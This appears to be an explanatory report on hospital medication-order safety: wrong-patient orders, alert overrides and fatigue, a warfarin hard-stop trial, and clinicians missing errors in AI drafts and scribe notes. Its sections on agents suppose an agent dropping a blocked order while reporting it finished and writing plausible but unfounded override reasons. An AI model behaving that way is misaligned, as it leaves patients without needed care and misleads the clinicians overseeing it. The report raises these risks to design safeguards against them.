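Some of these events are not errors. A doctor might cancel a duplicate order and then order the same drug for the next patient. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) investigated 223 events and confirmed 170 (76%) as errors. They also applied the measure to a year of orders at four hospitals and estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient. Columbia University puts the rate at 58 per 100,000 orders and says one clinician in six made the mistake at least once.

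The group phoned clinicians soon after each event, while they still remembered it. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the confirmed errors. A physician would switch to a second chart to answer a question and then continue ordering in that chart. Only 10.6% of the errors came from clicking on the neighboring name in a list, which experts had blamed.

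The measure finds only the errors that clinicians catch quickly. If nobody notices that the potassium went to the wrong patient, nobody cancels the order and the program misses the error. Spector and colleagues accept this limitation because caught errors are far more common than harmful ones and seem to arise in the same way, so a trial can count enough of them to compare two safeguards.

Adelman and colleagues used the retract-and-reorder measure in a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click to confirm them. Another group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. Compared with a third group that saw no prompt, clicking reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%, and typing reduced them by 40%. Typing probably works better because the clinician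 has to think of the patient, whereas it is easy to click without reading.

These prompts take time. In five New York emergency departments, a prompt that made physicians wait at least 2.5 seconds cut wrong-patient orders from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. NEJM Journal Watch calculates that averting each error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, though each physician spent only about two minutes a shift on the prompts. A photograph of the patient at the top of the chart takes none of the physician's time. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders among more than 2.5 million orders when the chart showed a photograph. At a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*,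 found 40% lower odds of these events when there was a photograph. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with a photograph may have differed in other ways.

*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) found that limiting clinicians to one open chart at a time did not significantly change the rate of wrong-patient errors. The study covered 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders. Clinicians limited to one chart made these errors in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions, against 88.0 for those allowed four. The test was weaker than its size suggests, because clinicians allowed four charts had only one open in about two thirds of their sessions. Federal guidance once recommended the one-chart limit, which seems sensible if interruptions cause most of these errors.

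The revised federal guide drops the limit. In *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain that the limit had also led some clinicians to borrow a colleague's login or give orders verbally. Both workarounds make it harder to know who gave each order.

### The pharmacist's review

A pharmacist may question a potassium order for a patient with failing kidneys even if the software gave no warning. But if the order is for 20 mEq and the patient has low potassium and healthy kidneys, the pharmacist has no reason to object, even if the physician meant the order for another patient.

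Good figures on how many errors pharmacists catch are hard to find, because a study can easily count the orders they question but not the ones they should have questioned. *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services* reports on a Chinese hospital pharmacy that prepares intravenous drugs. Over three months in 2019, its reviewers judged 16,488 of 709,040 orders inappropriate, or 2.3%, and resolved 86% of the problems. A year later, after the pharmacy had added a database of rules that ward staff could also consult, reviewers judged 1.7% of orders inappropriate and resolved 99% of the problems. These figures show that prescribers usually accept corrections and that good software helps reviewers resolve more problems, but they don't show how many bad orders reviewers missed.

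Some harmful orders get past pharmacists. Classen and colleagues point out that the Leapfrog orders come from cases in which patients were harmed even though a pharmacist had reviewed the order. They therefore advise hospitals not to leave gaps in the software for pharmacists to cover.

### Barcodes at the bedside

Errors in giving a drug are especially hard to catch because there is usually no later check. They account for about a third of drug injuries in hospital, and staff catch fewer than 2% of them in time, according to research cited in *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration*. Barcode scanning adds a check before the drug is given. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and software compares both with the order.

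*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010) studied the introduction of barcodes on 35 units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Observers watched nurses give 6,723 doses without the system and 7,318 with it, according to one of the researchers in The Oncology Pharmacist. The error rate, excluding doses given at the wrong time, fell from 11.5% to 6.8%, according to Digital Health. Errors in copying orders onto the nurses' medication list disappeared because nobody had to copy them any more.

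The observers recorded errors that might have caused injury but did not measure injuries. The Hospitalist adds that the hospital already had order entry and barcodes in its pharmacy, so another hospital might see different results. Weatherford and colleagues note that nurses can also defeat the system by scanning a spare copy of the wristband away from the bedside.

Barcode scanning, like a nurse's check of the five rights, relies on the order being correct. If a physician orders potassium for patient 123 by mistake, the pharmacy labels the dose for patient 123, the nurse scans patient 123's wristband, and the label and wristband match. Scanning protects a patient from receiving a dose labeled for someone else, but it doesn't help when the physician wrote the order in the wrong chart.

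### If an agent placed the order

If an agent wrote the order, the pharmacist and the barcode scanner would still check it. The scanner would work as before, with the same blind spot, but the pharmacist's review would change a little. When a pharmacist questions a physician's order, the physician can usually explain it or realize the mistake. If the agent chose the drug and dose, the physician who takes the call may know no more about the reasons than the pharmacist does. An agent could also produce orders faster than a pharmacy can review them carefully.

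Dose limits and other decision support compare an order with a rule and the chart, so in principle they don't depend on who wrote it. But the hospital has to make sure that they run on orders arriving through the agent's connection. A good Leapfrog score doesn't show that they do, because a clinician enters the test orders at the ordinary screen. The hospital could send the same dangerous orders through the agent's connection, using fictitious patients, and count how many the system catches. It would also need to decide what happens after a warning, because a block stops the order regardless of who placed it, but an on-screen warning has no effect if nobody sees it.

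Order sets could be more useful for agents than for people. A hospital can restrict an agent to orders from an approved set and limit what it may change, whereas a physician needs the freedom to write unusual orders. This restriction would rule out an order for 200 mEq of potassium, but it would not stop the agent from picking a standard dose for a patient who should have none.

Identity prompts depend most on having a person at the screen. Typing a patient's initials works because the physician has a particular patient in mind and may notice that the chart belongs to someone else. An agent that has opened the wrong chart can copy the initials, sex and age from that chart and pass the prompt every time. A photograph would not help the agent either, though it might help a clinician who reviews the draft. For an agent, a separate program should check that the patient named in the order is the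 one the clinician asked about. If the clinician started the agent from an open chart, a "patient" scope gives much the same protection by keeping the agent out of every other chart.

Hospitals would also lose their best way of counting wrong-patient orders. The retract-and-reorder program is designed to skip computer-generated orders. Even if it included them, it would find only the mistakes that the agent noticed and corrected by placing the order again for the right patient. If a physician fixed the error, the log would show two different names and the program would not count it. Spector and colleagues suggest extending the measure to orders that one clinician places and another cancels and corrects. A hospital could adapt that version to count the agent orders that staff have to fix.

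## Why do clinicians override most alerts, and what would an agent do with them?

Decision support shows alerts, or warnings, while a clinician writes or signs an order. Clinicians override most of them, meaning they go ahead with the order anyway, so even a correct warning about a dangerous order may change nothing. An override can be the right decision, because the alert may be wrong, or the clinician may know about the risk and have a plan for it. Researchers therefore measure both how often clinicians override alerts and how often a reviewer who reads the chart afterward agrees with the override.

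### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Both figures vary by alert type.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
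|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

These ranges are too wide for a hospital to rely on another hospital's figure. Clinicians override kidney alerts about as readily as allergy alerts, but reviewers judge the kidney overrides appropriate much less often. In one study in the review, reviewers judged just 12% of kidney overrides appropriate, which is below the range that Poly and colleagues give. A potassium alert for a patient with failing kidneys would count as a kidney alert.

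*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied drug interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals. Clinicians overrode about 60% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Many of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The share of appropriate overrides might be higher or lower among clinicians who override less often.

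In 121 of the 338 appropriate overrides, the clinician had said they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended, but the charts showed that only 43 (35.5%) did so. Across all the reasons clinicians gave, the reason proved correct or the promised action followed in 214 of the 338 cases, which is only 43% of all 496 overrides.

Physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts (92%) in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). The most common reason was again that the physician would monitor the patient. The researchers did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, so careless physicians, useless alerts or both could explain the rate. It is close to the 90% that *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision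 support systems* (2024) found by pooling 16 studies, as reported in *MARD* (2026), a paper on predicting interactions with a small language model.

Clinicians have overridden a growing share of allergy alerts over time. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) reports that clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode about 50% of allergy alerts in 1995 and about 80% in 2002. By 2013, clinicians there and at Massachusetts General Hospital overrode 89.7% of allergy alerts for opioids. Clinicians override opioid alerts more often than most, so the 2013 figure slightly exaggerates the trend. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reports that the override rate for all drugs rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Clinicians overrode opioid alerts almost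 as often when the recorded reaction was life-threatening (87.8%) as when it was not (89%).

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports the latest figure, which is higher still. In 2023, clinicians at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for a related drug. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, often after the allergy was recorded.

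Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of these alerts. They assume the patients tolerated the earlier doses, but they checked only that the patients had received them. This matters because inappropriate overrides carry about six times the risk of a drug injury, according to research the paper cites. Correcting the allergy list would be safer than suppressing the alert, but hospital clinicians told Topaz and colleagues that they were reluctant to change the list because they saw that as the primary care doctor's job. A false allergy entry can therefore set off the same alert at every admission.

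### Why most alerts are false

Arithmetic partly explains why clinicians override most alerts. Suppose clinicians write 1,000 orders, of which 20 are dangerous. An alert appears for 90% of the dangerous orders (90% sensitivity) and 10% of the safe ones (90% specificity).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe orders | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All orders | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

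Only 18 of the 116 alerts, about one in six, are true. A physician with perfect judgment would obey those 18 and override the other 98, an override rate of 84%, so a high rate doesn't prove that anyone has stopped paying attention. But a physician who overrides every alert without reading it is also right 84% of the time, and has little chance to notice the 18 mistakes.

Making the alert more sensitive barely changes the share of alerts that are false. At 100% sensitivity, it would catch the two dangerous orders it now misses but still produce 98 false warnings. Raising the specificity from 90% to 99% would cut the false warnings to about 10, and nearly two thirds of all alerts would then be true.

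Real alerts can be worse than this example. Kleiner, Haghverdi and colleagues (2026) write that fewer than 10% of the interactions that databases flag show any clinical effect. Intensive care specialists and pharmacists in the Netherlands, however, judged 62% of potential interaction alerts clinically relevant, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The figures measure different things, since an interaction can deserve a physician's attention without harming the patient.

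### Repetition, workload and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention among people who see many alerts, most of little use. One explanation is that clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort. If so, a hospital should remove useless alerts and reduce clinicians' workload. Another is that people respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it, in which case changing its appearance might be enough.

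*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared these explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, a typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts and more than 4,000 reminders, such as a notice that a vaccine was due. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

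Clinicians seem to accept fewer alerts when a single visit brings many of them, especially repeats about the same patient. How busy the clinician is overall seems to matter less. The evidence is weaker for drug alerts than for reminders because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room for the rate to fall. Some alerts do evidently lose their effect over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

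*MARD* attributes overrides to the content of alerts rather than their volume, arguing that a bare warning of a "possible interaction" gives the clinician nothing to act on. The paper does not test this, but the idea fits the results of *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. That study covers warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers, which clinicians probably did not already know about the patient. They accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), with no clear decline between 2020 and 2024. The acceptance rate was 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% when the patient had not.

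Timing also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

### Showing fewer alerts

Hospitals can switch off the weakest alerts and rewrite others. In *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022) examined 11,350 alerts of the highest severity at a hospital in Jeddah. They calculated that refining 14 alerts and switching off four would remove about 32% of the total. One error was that the software treated the salt solution used to mix an antibiotic as part of a patient's allergy, so it warned about a different antibiotic mixed in the same solution.

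An alert can also use more of the chart. Naeem and colleagues cite a study of alerts for dangerously high potassium in which accounting for each patient's risk factors cut the number of alerts by 92.8%. For the potassium order, such an alert would appear if the patient's kidneys were failing, but usually not otherwise.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel used machine learning to flag unusual prescriptions. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that the system produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and that these led to over eight times as many changes in prescribing. The system is a commercial product and the account is a case study, so the figures need confirmation from a controlled trial.

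Severity tiers can show less serious alerts without interrupting the clinician. In the primary care practices that Slight and colleagues studied, alerts for the most serious interactions required the clinician to stop one of the drugs. Clinicians could override middle-tier alerts by giving a reason, and the mildest alerts appeared without interrupting the order. The practices had also spent years removing false alerts. Clinicians accepted 40% of middle-tier alerts, compared with about 10% of interaction alerts in the pooled studies. The tiers and the removal of false alerts may explain the difference, although the practices also differed from other sites in other ways. Nearly a third of the sampled overrides were still inappropriate.

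Another approach is to send alerts to a pharmacist, who passes on only those that matter. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites a study in which pharmacist review raised the share of true alerts from 20.1% to 71%. The physician gets fewer false alerts, but the pharmacist still has to read them.

Most of this research counts alerts and responses rather than injuries. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research through 2024, describes interaction checking's benefit to patients as unproven.

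### Making alerts harder to dismiss

Many systems require a reason for an override, to make the clinician stop and think. The reasons are often uninformative. Physicians in Birmingham told Masud and colleagues that they anticipate false alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. In Boston, 44.9% of the opioid overrides had no recorded reason.

At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, physicians who wanted to override an alert about drugs that should not be combined had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed every day. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, counted 170 such alerts in a year after merging repeats. Physicians cancelled 59 of the orders and overrode 111 alerts (65.3%). The combinations they prescribed anyway included potassium chloride with diuretics that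 make the body retain potassium.

The physicians could not have overridden these alerts by reflex, so they presumably thought the combinations were justified. The researchers found no recorded harm from them in up to 28 months of follow-up, but 111 cases are too few to rule out a harm that affects two or three patients in every 100. The study also does not show whether the physicians who cancelled were right.

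### A hard stop that worked too well

A hard stop is a block that the person placing the order cannot override alone. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomized trial, conducted at two Philadelphia hospitals, of an alert that was almost a hard stop. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions of proven importance. Some patients still need both drugs.

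The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was already the practice. In the other group, the system refused to process the second drug. According to *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), clinicians could get around this by calling the pharmacy or by stating on the screen that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They gave that reason for only seven alerts.

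The block had a large effect. Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, which happened after 57.2% of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the block would have appeared. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

The researchers also checked every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and they found four in the group with the block. One received the antibiotic three days late. Another, who was critically ill, never got the preventive antibiotic they needed. The other two went without warfarin for one day and three days. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered them serious enough to stop the trial about a month early. The board had at first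 questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was sure the block would work and did not want to deprive the control group of it.

The blocks concerned 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a needed treatment delayed or missed. Strom and Schinnar accept that the balance of benefit and harm is unclear, because nobody reviewed how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. The trial's measure of success was also flawed, because it would have included cases where a clinician gave up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed. Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, for cases such as a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects.

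### Do alerts appear when an agent places the order?

All of these alerts depend on a clinician at a screen. To see what happens without one, it helps to know how a record requests advice. CDS Hooks is a standard through which activity in the health record triggers a request to separate decision-support software. One of the trigger points is called "order-sign". According to HL7's *Order Sign*, it comes when a clinician is ready to sign one or more orders, which are normally still drafts. The record sends the software the user, the patient and the full details of the orders, and the software replies with information or suggestions. An invented exchange about the potassium order might look like this in simplified form:

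```
trigger:      order-sign
user:         Dr. Lee (practitioner)
patient:      123
draft order:  potassium chloride, oral, 20 mEq, once

reply:        Kidney function very low. Repeat the potassium
              test before giving more.
```

Dr. Lee can then change, cancel or sign the order. If an agent leaves a draft order for Dr. Lee to sign on the ordinary screen, the alert should appear to Dr. Lee as usual.

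The CDS Hooks trigger for signing orders may not fire if the agent sends an order that is already active. Such an order never reaches a point where a clinician is ready to sign it, so the definition does not clearly require the trigger. HL7 expects the user to be a practitioner and does not cover orders that arrive from outside software. HL7's *Supported Hooks* likewise describes a related trigger in terms of a user creating an order. A vendor can still check incoming orders, and many records have built-in alerts that do not use CDS Hooks. There seem to be no published figures on how often alerts appear for orders placed by agents. Until a hospital has tested its own system, it should assume that some alerts do not appear for these orders.

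The hospital could also have the agent's software send each proposed order to the decision-support service before writing anything. The agent would then receive any alert itself and have to respond to it.

### What an agent might do with an alert

An agent can process the hundredth alert about a patient as fully as the first, so the repeats that wore down the New York clinicians should matter less. It could also complete follow-up that clinicians promise but forget. If it overrides a potassium alert on the grounds that someone will monitor the patient, it can draft the order for a repeat blood test in the same step.

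However, the agent still has to work out which alerts are true. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, that means separating 18 true alerts from 98 false ones, assuming no one else intervenes.

| What the agent does | Dangerous orders that go ahead | Safe orders it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides every alert | 20 | 0 |
| Obeys every alert | 2 | 98 |
| Judges each alert with 90% accuracy | About 4 | About 10 |

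The good result in the last row depends on the assumption that the agent and the alert make unrelated mistakes. If a false entry in the allergy list triggers an alert, an agent that relies on the same list will probably follow the alert.

Stopping a safe order can also harm the patient, as the Philadelphia trial showed. A clinician who hits a block knows that the order did not go through, but an agent might drop the order and report that it has finished, so that nobody knows the patient is still waiting for an antibiotic. A hospital should therefore make the agent notify a named clinician whenever it abandons an order because of an alert. Automatic checks on an agent's writes can block needed care in the same way.

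When a physician overrides an alert by choosing "other" and leaves the explanation blank, a reviewer can see that the reason is missing. A language model can write a convincing reason for almost any override, so it would be better to require the agent to cite specific facts from the chart that ordinary software can check, such as a potassium of 3.2 at 01:30 and a normal kidney test.

The cautious choice is for the agent to pass every alert to a person. In the example, that person would receive 116 alerts, 98 of them false, and would have the same reasons as before to stop reading them, as well as fatigue from reviewing drafts. The agent would reduce the burden only if it could safely dismiss some alerts by itself.

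There is little evidence that an agent could handle alerts on its own. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on prescribing errors in 16 clinical specialties. A pharmacist working with the model did best, with an accuracy of 61%. About 57% of the problems the pair raised were real, and they found 61% of the real problems. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist alone. That is a good argument for giving pharmacists such a tool, but it doesn't show that the tool could work unattended.

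*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a 2025 review, advises hospitals to send alerts to a clinician and never let a model change drugs automatically, partly because GPT-4 missed several important interactions in simulated cases. Newer models probably miss fewer, but finding an interaction is a different task from deciding whether to disregard an alert about it. A physician may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or that the infection is more dangerous than the risk of bleeding, and the chart may mention neither.

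No trial has yet had agents place orders in a working record, or a realistic copy of one, and receive its alerts. Researchers would have to count both the dangerous orders the agents placed despite the alerts and the needed treatments they dropped. The Philadelphia researchers found the second problem only because they looked for it every month.

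## Does a clinician's signature catch the errors in a machine's draft?

The usual safeguard for an agent that writes to the record is to have a clinician sign its drafts. This works only if the clinician notices their errors, and experiments show that clinicians often miss errors in machine output. Most of the evidence concerns messages, notes and diagnoses, so it applies only indirectly to draft orders.

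### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias produces errors of commission, as when a physician signs an excessive potassium dose because the agent proposed it, and errors of omission, as when a physician forgets the repeat blood test because the draft did not include one.

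Clinicians were already missing machine errors before language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of heart tracings that a machine had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In another study it cites, wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. This second study is closer to the situation of a clinician reviewing an agent's draft order, because the clinicians were writing prescriptions.

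### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed the signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

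In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four AI drafts that contained errors. On average, a doctor missed the errors in two thirds of these drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each flawed draft unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors said afterward that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

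The study was small and had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Doctors might also take more care with real patients, whom they often know. But Biro and colleagues suspect that the many good drafts made the doctors less vigilant. Errors should be rarer in real use than the study's four in 18, so this effect could be stronger there.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. That suggests they read the drafts, but a clinician can shorten a message or soften its tone and still leave a clinical error in it.

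### Wrong advice about diagnoses

Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions.

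Physicians who received flawed AI suggestions in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for physicians who received only error-free suggestions. The scores cover all six cases, so the gap was probably larger on the three with flawed suggestions. Both groups had AI suggestions and the training, so the trial doesn't show how either would have done without them.

Wrong AI advice misleads even experienced radiologists, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was an AI's advice. The advice was always right for the first 10 images, to build trust, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.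 A real product would make fewer errors, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

Sánchez's review also includes a smaller study of 10 breast-screening readers, in which the AI failed to mark some cancers. The readers found 71% of those cancers on their own but only 39% with the AI's prompts. An agent's draft could have the same effect if clinicians assume that it mentions every problem.

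Two pathology studies report lower percentages, but they count every case, including the many in which the AI was right, whereas the mammography figures count only cases with wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's, then switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6% of observations. These low percentages may mean that the AI seldom erred rather than that people caught its mistakes.

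### What three AI scribes got wrong

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. Some of the consultations were recordings of clinicians with actors, and the researchers wrote 40 of them. None involved a real patient.

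AI models searched every note for errors, using the transcript as evidence. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each candidate error that seemed important, and another model settled disagreements. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 remained. A physician on the research team reviewed a sample of 21 and upheld 20, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error, but the figure depends heavily on the standard. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 27.8%. When one of the same models applied the looser standard of an informal read before signing, it found something to correct in 96.5%.

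The largest group of findings, 111 in all, concerned allergies and medicines. Several findings could describe the same mistake, so the researchers estimate about 47 distinct errors. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Because of that entry, a clinician could withhold aspirin from a patient who is having a heart attack. One note replaced the patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, and another listed half the prescribed dose of paracetamol.

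Invented identity was the next largest group, with 93 findings and about 49 distinct errors. The scribes sometimes made up a name or sex that the recording did not establish. A patient who gave his name as John Smith was recorded as a 32-year-old woman, and another patient's name was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply these details. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

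Some scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. In one consultation, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as issued prescriptions. An agent that turned the same conversation into orders might draft one for each antibiotic.

All of these errors were in drafts that no clinician had reviewed for signature, so the census does not show how many would have remained in the signed record. A doctor who had just seen John Smith would probably notice the wrong sex but might miss a halved dose. The researchers expect the plausible errors to survive review but did not test this. They also had no clinician-written notes from the same consultations to compare with the drafts.

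A live pilot reported by Fox and colleagues in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* came closer to practice. In it, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them, reporting accidental omissions in 18% of those rated. But physicians can report only the errors they notice, so this figure too leaves out any they would have signed without noticing.

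### How many errors end up signed

Suppose an agent writes 100 drafts a day, 2% of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. The agent makes two errors a day, and the reviewer misses 40% of them:

```
100 drafts × 0.02 wrong × 0.40 missed = 0.8 signed errors a day
```

That is about 290 a year. The result changes with the number of drafts, the agent's accuracy and the reviewer's attention.

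| Drafts a day | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Signed errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 90% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2% | 60% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2% | 33% | 1.3 |
| 500 | 2% | 60% | 4 |
| 500 | 2% | 33% | 6.7 |
| 100 | 1% | 20% | 0.8 |

The doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues caught about 33% of the errors. Catch rates vary widely with the task and the person. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 12 radiologists looked for missing words in text and caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. The number of errors that clinicians sign off on at a hospital could therefore depend largely on who is on duty.

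A reviewer who receives more drafts will probably spend less time on each. At a minute per draft, 100 drafts take an hour and 40 minutes, and 500 take more than eight hours. If the number of drafts rises fivefold, the number of errors in signed drafts could therefore rise more than fivefold.

The last row of the table shows how a better agent might bring no benefit. The agent makes half as many errors, but the reviewer comes to trust it and catches only 20% of them, so the same 0.8 errors a day get through. The 20% is invented, but Biro and colleagues suspected this loss of vigilance in their study.

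The calculation does not include checks made after the clinician signs. A pharmacist may still catch some errors in signed drug orders, but usually no one checks a signed note again.

### Making review stronger

Showing the source beside each claim can help reviewers. Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A potassium result of 3.2, shown with its time beside the proposed dose, takes seconds to check. A paragraph arguing that the patient needs potassium is less useful, because the physician must read the chart to check it. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation.

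A source beside each claim does not show the clinician what the agent left out. The potassium draft could link to a real low result and omit the patient's kidney function. The signing screen should therefore always show the results that matter for that type of order, whether or not the agent looked at them.

Software can also highlight likely errors. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that marks unsupported sentences in an AI-written summary and important source sentences that the summary seems to omit. In 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of omissions without the system and 60.3% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The clinicians and the highlights together covered 79.0%, and reviews with the system took no longer. The three reviewers also co-wrote the paper.

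Highlighting can also add to alert fatigue. For hospital discharge summaries, the system marked about two thirds of the source sentences. Marking what a draft would change in the record is simpler, because software can compare the old and new versions exactly. If an agent proposes to raise a dose from 20 to 40 mEq, the physician should see both numbers. *CARE* did not test this kind of highlighting.

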